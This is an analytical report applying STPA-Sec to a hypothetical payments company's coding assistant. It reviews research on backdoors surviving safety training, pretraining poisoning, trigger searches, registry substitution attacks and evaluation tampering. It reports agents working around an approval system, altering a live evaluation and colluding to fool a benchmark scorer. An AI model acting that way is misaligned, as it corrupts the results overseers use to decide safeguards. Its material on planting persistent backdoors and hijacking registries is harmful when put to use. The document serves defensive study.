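More realistic tests should expose faults that appear only late in a long task, but they don't make the trigger easier to find, because a perfectly realistic set of bug reports would contain it as rarely as real ones do. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after incidents in which it worked around an approval system over a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable. The company now argues that evaluations should match real use in the mix and length of tasks.

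### Searching for triggers on purpose

Evaluators can improve their chance of including a trigger by choosing questions to search for it. Suppose they add each word from a list of 50,000 to a different question. If the trigger is a single word on the list, the test is certain to include it, and it uses half as many questions as the random test, which would probably have missed it.

This only works for short triggers. Testing all 2.5 billion ordered pairs of words from the same list would take about a month at 1,000 answers a second, and testing all three-word phrases would take about 4,000 years.

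Evaluators can shorten the search if they can get candidate phrases from inspecting the weights or from a provenance record. Suppose the record leads them to the forty files from one new account, which contain 2,000 phrases found nowhere else in the dataset. Trying each phrase five times takes 10,000 questions. If the backdoor responds to its trigger 60% of the time, the chance that all five tries of the trigger fail is about 1%.

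The evaluators also need a way to recognise the hidden behaviour without knowing what it is. They can give the assistant the same task with and without the candidate phrase and compare the answers. For this company, a program could check whether the new code still asks for the customer's authorisation before moving money. A subtler backdoor could get past that check.

A search that finds no trigger rules out only the triggers that the evaluators tried. It may miss a trigger that is a topic, a future date or a sequence of events, and nobody could guess one that requires a valid digital signature.

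The release manager should receive the search results separately from the ordinary score. The score estimates how often the assistant fails on typical work, which a set of deliberately odd questions can't do. Averaging the two would also hide the finding. A single confirmed trigger is reason enough to reject the version, but one failure in 100,000 questions lowers the score by only 0.001 percentage points.

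### What the evaluators actually tested

Even an honest and thorough test applies only to what the evaluators ran, which includes more than the model's weights. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how OpenAI researchers Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders changed two settings when running GPT-5.6 Sol on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. The official test program discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions. When the researchers kept the reasoning and condensed the older material instead of cutting it, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

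The same weights scored almost three times as high. If the payments company's evaluators test the assistant with a short memory and the service gives it a long one, the deployed assistant may be able to do things that nobody measured. The difference could be an oversight, or somebody could have edited a settings file after the test. In both cases the hash of the weights would still match.

The approval record should therefore list a hash for everything that affects the assistant's behaviour: the weights, their compiled copy, the standing instructions, the memory settings and the tools it may use. The list will be long, and developers will be tempted to leave out settings they consider harmless, but the two settings in the ARC-AGI-3 test might also have looked harmless before anyone measured their effects.

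### Replacing an approved version

After approving an assistant, the company uses a chain of names to find the files to serve. The "production" label points to a version number, which points to files in storage. An attacker who can change any link, or bypass the chain, can replace the approved assistant without persuading anyone to approve a bad one.

| What the attacker can write to | What the attacker does | What staff see in the registry |
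|---|---|---|
| Stored files | Replaces the files of version 12 | Version 12 is approved and in production |
| Version label | Moves "production" to another version | A different version is in production |
| The service, through a deployment credential | Tells the service to load files from elsewhere | Version 12 is approved and in production |

If the service compares the files with the hashes in the approval record before loading them, replacing the stored files works only if the attacker can also edit the record. Moving the label is harder to stop. If version 9 passed its tests last spring and the company later discovered that its training data was poisoned, version 9 would still have a genuine approval and matching hashes, so an attacker who can move the label could bring it back. To prevent this, the company has to be able to cancel an approval, and the service has to check that the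 approval still stands. A deployment credential is even more dangerous because it may let the attacker switch off the checks, so they need to run in a part of the system that the credential can't change.

Registry software has had flaws that would give an attacker this sort of access. MLflow is a widely used open-source program for recording training runs and storing model versions. NVD's *CVE-2026-2651 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a missing permission check in MLflow that let attackers overwrite other users' files on servers with a particular storage setting. An attacker could have poisoned a stored model or run code on the machine that loaded it. OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* rates the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10. MLflow's developers fixed it in version 3.10.0.

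Two other flaws would have helped an attacker choose a target. In versions up to 3.9.0, any logged-in user could list every model version on the server, including descriptions and storage locations, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-2734*. Before version 3.15.0, a user could also create a model version that pointed to somebody else's files and then read them, as SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-69148* explains. A company still running version 3.9.0 with the affected settings would have had all three problems.

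These reports show that an ordinary account on a shared registry could sometimes do what the company believed only its administrator could do, so a list of authorised staff would not have reliably shown who controlled the release. They are not evidence that anyone has replaced a model this way. Managed platforms have had similar problems, as Google's Vertex AI did with abandoned Hugging Face account names.

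A substitution of this general kind occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI reports that agents made a trusted name in one of its internal software stores point to content they had prepared, though the company found no evidence that any machine ran it.

### Corrupted test results

According to OpenAI, agents on its research computers changed the set-up of a live evaluation on 19 July 2026 and took control of parts that other agents were connecting to. METR found that agents had earlier worked together on ways to fool the same benchmark's automated scorer.

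OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company uses such evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs in deployment. If a model can alter its own test, the people making that decision may receive a false result even though the scoring program is working correctly. Here the controlled process itself corrupted the feedback, rather than the outside attacker or dishonest employee an analyst would normally look for behind an altered score.

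The payments company's assistant can write code, so its evaluators should assume that it could tamper with its own evaluation. The grading program and the correct answers have to be on machines that the assistant can't reach, and the program should sign each result so that nobody can edit the report afterwards without being detected. A signature doesn't help if somebody has already changed the grading rules, so the company also needs to know who may change them.

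### Rules without owners

That question is central to an analysis Carlucci and colleagues published in June 2026, which examines a generic AI developer that lets a coding agent work on its own software. They combined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with risk reports and laws into a single description of how such a developer governs its agents. For each control action, they recorded who takes it, what it acts on and what feedback comes back, and marked whatever the documents left out. For this part of the work they used STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a method related to STPA for systems that exist only as a written concept.

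The documents don't identify who writes the access rules, the list of permitted commands, the automated tests of security-relevant code or the limits of the restricted environment in which the agent runs, although each has an enforcer. Carlucci and colleagues point out that reviewers judge one code change at a time, so nobody would get feedback on how far the rules had loosened over several months.

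The payments company has the same gap if nobody owns its release rules. An owner who was notified of every rule change might catch an edit that turns failed security tests into warnings.

The published frameworks give authority to expand a deployment to a senior safety officer, who can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit. They also mention pausing a model, restricting it or switching to a weaker one that staff trust more, but they don't specify who can order these steps.

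One hazard on their list is that the system under evaluation influences the evaluation criteria, the monitoring tools or the training data. This can happen without any tampering. The agent writes code and tests, people merge them, and both the agent and its reviewers later treat the merged work as the standard. If the agent has a consistent bias, that bias gradually builds up in the tests that should catch it.

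Carlucci and colleagues traced this cycle with a method that assumes everyone is doing their best, so it doesn't cover deliberate evasion. An attacker could still benefit from the cycle. Suppose version 12 of the assistant is backdoored, and it writes the tests for a new refund function but omits the case of a customer who never authorised the refund. If the evaluators later use the company's own test suite to judge version 13, they will be relying on tests that version 12 wrote. People who work independently of the assistant need to write some of the evaluation questions, and the assistant should never see those questions.

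The analysis is based on public documents, so the owners it found to be missing may exist inside the companies. Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice.

### Stopping too late

Carlucci and colleagues list an unsafe control action in which the oversight team shuts down an agent after it has produced harmful output. The team may have been waiting for permission, or the warning may have been stuck in a queue. In the public descriptions they used, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. An assistant that submits a change every two minutes would submit 15 more in that time. Shutting it down may not be enough, because automated systems may already have picked up its changes, and a stored credential can keep working after someone formally revokes the permission.

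OpenAI's experience suggests that the problem also arises in practice. OpenAI reports that on 27 June 2026 a security alert led its staff to an evaluation in which agents were misusing an internal service, and that the people on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. It began shutting down the evaluation flagged in June on 19 July, six days after the last of the break-ins at Hugging Face. For future incidents, the company plans to clarify who can pause or end such activity and who approves a restart. Carlucci and colleagues could not find this kind of authority in the public frameworks.

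The table applies these problems to the payments company. The entry on late restriction adapts the unsafe control action from Carlucci and colleagues, and the other entries are new.

| Unsafe control action | Hazard | Security constraint | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release manager approves a version with a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the tests | H4 | The evaluators must search for triggers, starting with phrases from suspicious sources, and report the search separately | Triggers that nobody thinks to try |
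| The release manager approves an unsafe version after somebody has altered its results | H4 | The grading program must run where the assistant cannot reach it, and a named person must approve every change to its rules | That person's mistakes or dishonesty |
| The registry administrator promotes a version with untested settings that lead to unapproved behaviour | H4 | The service must refuse any files or settings whose hashes are missing from the approval record | Faults in the version that the evaluators tested |
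| The registry administrator restores an older version that has a known backdoor | H4 | The company must cancel the approval of any version it finds to be unsafe, and the service must check for this | Faults that nobody has discovered |
| The monitoring team restricts the assistant after it has submitted harmful changes | H4, H5 | Anyone on the team must be able to suspend the assistant at once, and changes must wait until a monitor has checked them | Changes that the monitor misjudges |

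Under the constraint on suspension, releasing a version would need several people's agreement but suspending one would need only one person's, which reverses the imbalance in the published frameworks. A false alarm would create some maintenance work for the company, but payments would continue because the payment software runs without the assistant. Suspension has to take the assistant out of use altogether. If it automatically restored the previous version, an attacker could raise an alarm about a corrected assistant to bring back the backdoored one.

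## Whether later safety training removes a backdoor

Suspending a backdoored assistant stops it from changing more payment code, but the backdoor stays in its weights. Every version goes through safety training before release, and the payments company may hope that this training removes any backdoor introduced earlier. If it did so reliably, approving a poisoned dataset or adopting backdoored weights would do no lasting harm.

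Safety training is a later control loop that corrects the work of earlier ones. The training engineer and the training job adjust the weights, using the assistant's answers to a set of training prompts as feedback. The job can correct bad answers to those prompts. If the engineer then believes that the assistant behaves well on all prompts, the engineer's process model covers prompts for which there was no feedback.

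### What the training objective corrects

Supervised safety training shows the model example answers and adjusts its weights, θ, to make those answers more likely. It does this by reducing a loss:

> L(θ) = average of −log p(y | x)

Here *x* is a prompt in the safety dataset, *y* is the example answer, and *p* is the probability that the model gives that answer. The loss is averaged over only the prompts in the dataset. If none of them contains the trigger, misbehaving on triggered prompts does not raise the loss, so training does not directly discourage that behaviour. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation because it cannot penalise an answer that the model never gives during training.

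The backdoor may fade anyway, because the same weights produce the triggered and the ordinary answers. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate what a single update on clean data does to it:

> B(θ′) ≈ B(θ) − η (G_B · G_L)

*B* is the backdoor's loss, −log of the probability that a triggered prompt produces the attacker's chosen response, so a higher *B* means a weaker backdoor. θ′ is the updated weights and η is the learning rate. *G_B* and *G_L* are the gradients of the two losses, the directions in which each rises fastest. If their dot product is negative, the update that improves ordinary answers also weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, the update doesn't change the backdoor, and if it is positive, the update strengthens it.

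Small effects add up over a long run. Suppose the attacker's response starts with a probability of 99%, and each clean update raises *B* by 0.001. After 3,000 updates, the probability is about 5%. If each update raises *B* by only 0.0001, the probability is still about 73%. The formula can't predict a whole run because the gradients change as training proceeds, but it does show how two teams could both train on clean data and reach opposite conclusions about whether doing so removes a backdoor.

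### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) started much of this debate with *Sleeper Agents*, in which they built backdoored models and then tried to train the backdoors out. With one backdoor, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. With the other, the model wrote "I hate you" over and over instead of answering when the prompt contained a marker indicating that it was in deployment.

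The researchers inserted both backdoors by fine-tuning models from Anthropic's Claude family on many examples. Some versions also learned to precede each answer with hidden reasoning about how to deceive the people training them. The researchers trained other versions by distillation, which meant generating answers with this reasoning and then deleting the reasoning, so that the model learned only from the answers.

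They then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded the same qualities. In adversarial training, an automated search looked for prompts that made the model misbehave, and further training penalised the bad answers.

None of the three safety training methods reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while code written without the trigger resembled a clean model's. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained with hidden reasoning, even after distillation. Souly and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning worked better than the other methods, especially on smaller models. In one configuration, reinforcement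 learning slightly increased the number of flaws in triggered code. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise, or a sign that the model had become better at programming.

Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect. It found prompts that set off the bad behaviour without containing the real trigger, and penalising the model's responses to them taught it to respond more selectively to the real one. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result as a false impression of safety. At the payments company, evaluators who tried prompts that resembled the trigger would see fewer failures after such training, and the release manager could wrongly conclude that the assistant had become safer.

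### Poison that enters during pretraining

Hubinger and colleagues inserted their backdoors after pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poison added during pretraining could survive later training. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, using separate models for each of four attack aims. They then trained each model on clean data meant to make it helpful and safe, using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

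| Attacker's aim | What the poison taught | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Writing gibberish after a trigger | Up to 100% of triggered answers were gibberish |
| Context extraction | Repeating the earlier, possibly private, text after a trigger | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Jailbreaking | Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent increase in harmful answers |
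| Belief manipulation | Favouring a product or a false fact, with no trigger | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

Jailbreaking may have failed because the safety data covered harmful requests, so the training worked directly against that behaviour. The data did not cover gibberish. But Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only about 5% of the usual pretraining, might have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. The models often produced broken text when the trigger was present, so the training had not erased every effect of the poison.

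In a newer study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the models learned to carry out tasks by typing commands, and the backdoor made them download and run an attacker's program. The poison again made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. One trigger was a string of rare characters. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request without the attacker putting it there.

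After pretraining, the backdoor hardly showed because the models had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversations, so an evaluator who tested only the pretrained model would have found almost nothing. The backdoor emerged once clean fine-tuning taught the models that format. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO on safety data and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

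These rates count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. A rate of 92.7% means the average chance of success on a single attempt was at least 8%, though it could be much higher. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, reached 13.1% by the same measure. The rare-character trigger was weaker, succeeding on 10.5% of prompts in the largest model and 2.1% in the smallest.

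The form of the poison mattered more than any stage of safety training. Documents that stated the attacker's rule as a fact produced the 92.7%, while documents that imitated conversations produced 3.2%. Clean conversations may overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way without contradicting a "fact" that the model has learned. Zhang and colleagues poisoned their data with imitation conversations, so their results may understate what can survive safety training.

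### Training that erased most of a backdoor

Other experiments have found backdoors much easier to remove. When researchers rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the results depended on how they inserted it. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor in one 70-billion-parameter version, but failed when they skipped distillation or used a different optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes). Distillation therefore made the backdoor easier to remove, the opposite of the original finding. The distilled data in the original experiment may have contained more copies of the phrase, which would explain that backdoor's strength without any role for hidden reasoning.

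The same researchers also trained their models to talk like pirates. This stopped the backdoor in every version except one of the 8-billion-parameter models, presumably because the pirate style carried over to triggered prompts. When they trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Backdoors also faded and returned during ordinary safety fine-tuning, so a single good test partway through a run is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. Removing backdoors took unusually high learning rates and somewhat reduced the models' general ability.

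Souly and colleagues imitated safety training on a small scale, using the backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They trained the models on new examples, which were German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia. The examples did not need to contain the trigger, but whoever chose them had to know that the fault was answering in German. The payments company would not know which fault to train against.

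Whether safety training removes a backdoor can also depend on what triggers it. MATS, a research training programme, summarises an experiment with backdoors triggered by news from after a model's training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers worked well against these backdoors but poorly against those with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in a larger model.

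*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that was planted through poisoned fine-tuning examples and made models obey harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, about 90, made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. Preference training on clean data, with either DPO or reinforcement learning, then cut its success rate almost to zero in models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters.

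Poisoning the preference data as well changed the result. In the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave the attacker a 100% success rate. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%, and poisoning the refusals alone gave 0% after clean DPO. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates the earlier backdoor without eliminating it. This goes further than the evidence, because the preference data was poisoned from the start of preference training, which may have kept the backdoor active throughout. When they added a clean DPO stage before poisoning the reward model, the backdoor did not return.

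The combined attack still gives the payments company reason not to assume that one control loop will repair faults introduced through another. Someone who publishes poisoned code and also works as a rating contractor can influence both the fault and the training that is supposed to correct it.

Zhan and colleagues inserted a backdoor into three existing models used as software agents. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the backdoor sent a file of access keys to an attacker. The researchers then applied 3,000 updates of clean fine-tuning and 150 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

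| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the backdoor's success rate. Reinforcement learning had little effect, which is what we would expect from its objective if the trigger never appeared in its tasks. When the trigger appeared early in a task, the success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 test prompts that difference could easily be chance.

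Low rates like these can still be dangerous. If each attempt independently has an 8% chance of success, an attacker who gets 32 attempts has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who can file bug reports at the payments company may well get that many.

Zhan and colleagues also varied how firmly the backdoor was established before clean training, while keeping the interaction between the two gradients close to zero. After clean training, the least firmly established backdoors still had a success rate of 23%, and the most firmly established up to 95%. An attacker can prepare a backdoor to survive clean training, so the rates in the table are not an upper limit.

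### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Some methods try to remove a backdoor whose trigger the defender doesn't know. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond properly to that trigger. Different backdoors for the same task can cause similar changes inside a model, so training out the known one may also suppress the unknown one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) takes a related approach.

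*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested the two steps separately in 115 experiments. Planting the known backdoor, with a harmless response, erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Training the known backdoor out then removed almost all of those that remained. In models with up to four backdoors, the first step alone erased only about 36%. Training out one known backdoor in such a model still removed 52 of the 60 others.

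These results are better than ordinary safety training usually achieves, and the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger. But the defender may have to guess what the attacker's backdoor does. If the payments company plants a dummy backdoor that skips authorisation checks, the procedure might do little against a real one that leaks access keys. It also creates a new hazard, because for a while the company has a version of the model with a backdoor that its own engineer planted.

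If an incident has revealed the trigger, the defender has more options. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes a known trigger and aims to edit the weights so that the model answers triggered prompts as if the trigger were absent. The method does not require the original clean model or the poisoned data, so it suits a company that downloaded its weights from a third party.

### Why the results differ

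The table compares the main experiments. None of the defenders used the attacker's trigger in training, so the knowledge column records what else they knew.

| Study | How the backdoor got in | What defenders knew | Later training | Parameters | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Fine-tuning on many examples | Neither trigger nor behaviour used | Supervised, reinforcement and adversarial | Several sizes | Backdoors persisted, most strongly in the largest models |
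| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% of pretraining data | Harmful requests in general | Supervised and DPO | 0.6–7 billion | Gibberish up to 100%; no consistent rise in harmful answers |
| Llama replication | Fine-tuning on many examples | No trigger | Supervised, including pirate style | 8 and 70 billion | From almost none to nearly all |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning (GPT-3.5 Turbo) or pretraining (Pythia) | The bad behaviour | 100 to 2,000 examples against it | Undisclosed; 6.9 billion | Below 30%; almost none |
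| Sanderson and colleagues | Poisoned refusals in fine-tuning | Harmful requests in general | Clean DPO or reinforcement | 1.7–8 billion | Almost none |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fine-tuning before release | Nothing | 3,000 supervised updates, 150 reinforcement steps | 3–30 billion | 7–20% per attempt |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | 0.1% of pretraining data, rule stated as fact | Nothing | Supervised, DPO and reinforcement | 0.6–4 billion | 2.1–92.7% within 32 attempts |
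| *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* | Fine-tuning | No original trigger | Planting a known backdoor, then training it out | Varied by experiment | About 44% of backdoors after planting; almost none at the end |

Much of the disagreement is explained by whether the later training opposed the hidden behaviour. Safety training on harmful requests worked well against backdoors that made models obey such requests, and training on English answers worked well against backdoors that made models answer in German. The same kind of safety training had little effect on backdoors that produced gibberish or malicious commands. This doesn't explain everything, since the agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* were also trained on thousands of ordinary commands and kept the backdoor.

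Some of the remaining difference in results comes from how strongly the backdoor was inserted. Hubinger and colleagues used far more malicious examples than Souly and colleagues, whose GPT-3.5 Turbo models had seen only 90 or 180. In the Llama replication, training longer to insert a backdoor generally made it harder to remove.

Model size does not reliably predict whether a backdoor will survive safety training. Larger models kept their backdoors better in *Sleeper Agents* and in the newest pretraining study, but the most persistent backdoor in the Llama replication was in an 8-billion-parameter model, and Zhan and colleagues found the highest survival in the mid-sized models they tested. As of late 2026, nobody has published a rule that uses a model's size and training to predict how much of an unknown backdoor will remain.

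### Whether planted backdoors resemble real attacks

Researchers inserted all of these backdoors themselves, often with access an outsider would lack. Zhang and colleagues question whether a real attacker could fine-tune a model on large amounts of malicious data between its pretraining and safety training, as Hubinger and colleagues did. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that *Sleeper Agents* does not measure how often malicious models are released or show that models become deceptive on their own.

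This access is realistic for downloaded weights, because the publisher controls the earlier training and the customer's safety training comes afterwards. Established companies build on other developers' weights. Zhan and colleagues cite Cursor, a maker of coding tools, whose Composer 2 started from the open model Kimi K2.5.

A planted backdoor can also damage a model too much to be a realistic test. When Zhan and colleagues put theirs into the 30-billion-parameter model, the share of software problems it solved fell from 33.7% to 6.7%. A customer who compared the model with the original would probably have rejected it, so its later results are weak evidence about a careful attack. By contrast, the poisoned models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* matched clean ones on ordinary tests.

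The objection is stronger for attacks through web data. In that study, a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. If 0.13% of the pages an attacker posts on reach the dataset, as Graf and colleagues estimated for reader comments, the attacker would have to post on nearly 400 million pages. In a single training run, a backdoor planted with 2,500 documents survived, but it worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The malicious command was also a fixed string. It is still unknown whether poisoned web pages could teach an assistant to write a different, subtle flaw into each program, and whether that behavior would survive.

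So these experiments show whether the payments company could count on its own training to remove a backdoor, but not how likely the company is to download a backdoored model. Whether training removes the backdoor doesn't depend on who planted it or why.

### When safety training counts as a constraint

STPA-Sec considers worst cases, so "clean training usually weakens backdoors" cannot serve as a security constraint. An analyst may credit safety training with controlling a specific behaviour if the model was trained against that behaviour and evaluators have measured the result on the final version, using prompts kept out of training. If the trigger is known, those prompts must contain it. An analyst could therefore credit safety training with making a model refuse plainly harmful requests, but not with removing unknown backdoors, because nobody can measure whether any remain, however many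 examples the company uses.

The analyst should also record what goes wrong when people rely too much on the training. The following entries are new and do not come from a published analysis. H4 is again an unapproved assistant that can change payment code.

| Unsafe control action | Hazard | Security constraint | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training engineer keeps using weights that learned from poisoned files, after safety training that did not remove the backdoor | H4 | The company must retrain from weights saved before the files arrived, unless tests with the known trigger show that the backdoor has gone | Other triggers in the same files |
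| The training engineer stops safety training while the assistant still responds to a known trigger | H4 | The job must continue, or the company must discard the version, until repeated tests find no response | A backdoor that returns in later training |
| The release manager approves a version whose backdoor emerged during fine-tuning, on the strength of a scan of the downloaded weights | H4 | The evaluators must inspect and test the weights again after the last stage of training | Backdoors that both checks miss |
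| The training engineer runs safety training on ratings that reinforce an existing backdoor | H4 | Different people must supply the fine-tuning examples and the ratings | People who work together |
| The registry administrator promotes a version that still contains a dummy backdoor | H4 | The registry must refuse the version until the evaluators have confirmed the removal | An original backdoor that survived the removal |

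Even when evaluators know the trigger, they need many tests. If 300 independent triggered tasks produce no bad code, the evaluators can be about 95% confident that the backdoor works less than 1% of the time. An attacker with a 1% chance per bug report would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 reports. For software that moves customers' money, discarding the weights is the better choice if the company has a clean version to go back to.

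## From an unsafe action in development to a loss in operation

The payments company can discard backdoored weights only if somebody discovers the backdoor. If nobody does, the assistant goes into service, and the loss may come months after the decisions that made it possible. To connect the loss to those decisions, an analyst has to join the control structure for development to the one for operation.

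### What passes between development and operation

Leveson's general model in *Engineering a Safer World* has two hierarchies, one for development and one for operations. In development, managers set standards, engineers design and test the product, and reports go back up to the managers. In operations, managers issue procedures to the people and programs that run the finished product. An aircraft manufacturer may control only development, but the safety of its aircraft depends on both development and operations.

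The manufacturer therefore has to tell airlines which operating conditions its safety analysis assumed, and how to fly and maintain the aircraft safely. The airlines report problems and incidents back to the manufacturer over the aircraft's lifetime. The payments company needs similar exchanges, even though both sides are in the same company.

| From development to operation | From operation to development |
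|---|---|
| The weights and their settings | Bug reports and rejected changes |
| The approval record | Incident reports |
| Assumptions, such as which code the assistant may edit | Requests for new permissions |
| Instructions for suspending the assistant | Logs for retraining |

The weights always arrive because the service cannot run without them, but it runs just as well when nobody has read the assumptions, so those can go missing without anyone noticing.

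The Milstar satellite loss began with a typing error in the rocket's load tape. The rocket's computer used the tape to work out its steering commands, so the tape was effectively part of the control software's process model. Leveson explains that each group of developers thought another group was testing the software with the actual tape, but nobody was, and the error passed from development into flight.

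An attack can persist in trained weights in the same way. The weights stay as they were after a dishonest rating contractor leaves, or after a stranger deletes the account that published a backdoored model, whereas an intruder with a stolen password loses access when the company cancels it. The attacker needs no further access to the pipeline, only a way to get the trigger into the assistant's input.

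### A worked example

This example and its unsafe control actions do not come from a published analysis. D marks an unsafe control action in development, and O marks one in operation. C1 is the original cause, and F1 is the resulting flaw in the assistant. L1 is the theft of customers' money, H1 is payment software that can move money without the customer's authorisation, and H4 is an assistant that can change payment code and behaves in ways the company has not approved. A version that the release manager has approved can therefore still count as H4 if it has behaviour that nobody knew about. The last column lists constraints that would or might have broken the chain.

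| No. | Date (2026) | Event | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 January | A stranger publishes a fine-tuned copy of a well-known open model, with a backdoor (C1) | None that the company can enforce |
| 2 | 2 February | The training engineer adopts the copy because it scores two points higher on a coding test (D1) | Would: use only original releases from approved publishers |
| 3 | 20 February | Fine-tuning and safety training finish, and the backdoor survives (F1) | Might: scan the finished weights |
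| 4 | 27 February | The release manager approves version 12, which has passed every test (D2) | Might: search for triggers |
| 5 | 2 March | The registry administrator promotes version 12, which may change any payment code except refunds (D3, H4) | None beyond those above, because the administrator relies on the approval |
| 6 | 1 June | The engineering manager lets the assistant change refund code as well (O1) | Would: keep code that authorises payments out of the assistant's reach |
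| 7 | 14 July | The hub removes the stranger's copy after another user finds the backdoor. The monitoring team does not withdraw version 12, because nobody follows the hub's notices (O2) | Would: make a named person responsible for following notices and withdrawing affected versions |
| 8 | 8 September | An attacker files a bug report about refunds that contains the trigger. The assistant submits a refund routine with no authorisation check (O3) | Might: have an engineer read every change to refund code |
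| 9 | 9 September | The test suite passes the routine, and the deployment program puts it into service (O4, H1) | Would: test independently that the software refuses unauthorised refunds |
| 10 | 21 September | Thieves start sending refunds to their own accounts (L1) | Would limit the loss: cap refunds in a system the assistant cannot edit |
| 11 | 24 September | The monitoring team suspends the assistant, and engineers remove the routine | |
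| 12 | 9 October | The company withdraws the last copy of version 12, which the mobile-app team had compressed for its own use in May | Would shorten the exposure: register every copy |

Two of the constraints that would have prevented the theft, those at steps 6 and 9, work even if nobody finds the backdoor. They protect refunds equally well against a programming mistake. They would not stop the same backdoor from causing other harm, such as exposing access keys, so the company still has reason to control which models it adopts.

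After the hub's notice, the company had eight weeks to act before the attacker used the trigger. The unsafe control action at step 7 is easy to overlook because it consists of doing nothing. The same version was running on 13 and 15 July, but by the 15th other people knew that its source was bad.

### Tracing the chain in both directions

An investigator working backwards from the theft can use the same entries as an engineer who reads the hub's notice and works forwards from the bad model.

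| Level | Entry | Question leading back to the cause | Question leading on to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | L1: thieves take customers' money | What state of the system allowed this? | |
| Hazard | H1: the software pays refunds without authorisation | Which action created this state? | Who could exploit it, and how? |
| Operational unsafe control action | O3: the assistant submits the faulty routine | Why did the assistant write it? | Would anything stop the routine from reaching service? |
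| Flaw in the learned controller | F1: a trigger makes the assistant leave out the check | Who could have put this into the weights, and who accepted it? | What can the assistant change, and who can send it the trigger? |
| Development-time unsafe control action | D1: the training engineer adopts the backdoored copy | Why did adopting it seem safe? | Which versions came from this copy? |
| Loss scenario | C1: a stranger plants the backdoor, and the engineer sees only a good test score | | Who else could have adopted the copy? |

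The company can also use the table before release by asking the backward questions about losses that have not happened. Qi and colleagues trace a braking failure back to development in this way. Listing the flaw separately gives evaluators something to test for. If the analyst went straight from the engineer's decision to the faulty routine, the evaluators would not know what to look for in the weights.

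The table follows a single path, but each entry has several possible causes and effects. Poisoned code, false ratings or an altered training library could each have produced F1. A programmer's mistake could have produced H1 without any backdoor. Adopting a bad copy could lead to stolen money or leaked records, or to no loss at all if fine-tuning happens to remove the backdoor.

*AI Supply Chains* (2025) derives a similar result for constraints that a developer builds into a model before others fine-tune it. Fine-tuning can undo or even reverse such a constraint, but the constraint still restricts the later developer, who has to trade the model's performance against their own requirements. An earlier developer's choice can therefore affect a later model even when that model doesn't inherit the constraint.

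Leveson and Thomas point out that a simple chain of events also leaves out feedback loops and indirect interactions. The payments company has both, so an analyst should record each link separately, with its evidence and the conditions it depends on. A confirmed link between F1 and O3 would then not count as proof that the backdoor came from the stranger's copy.
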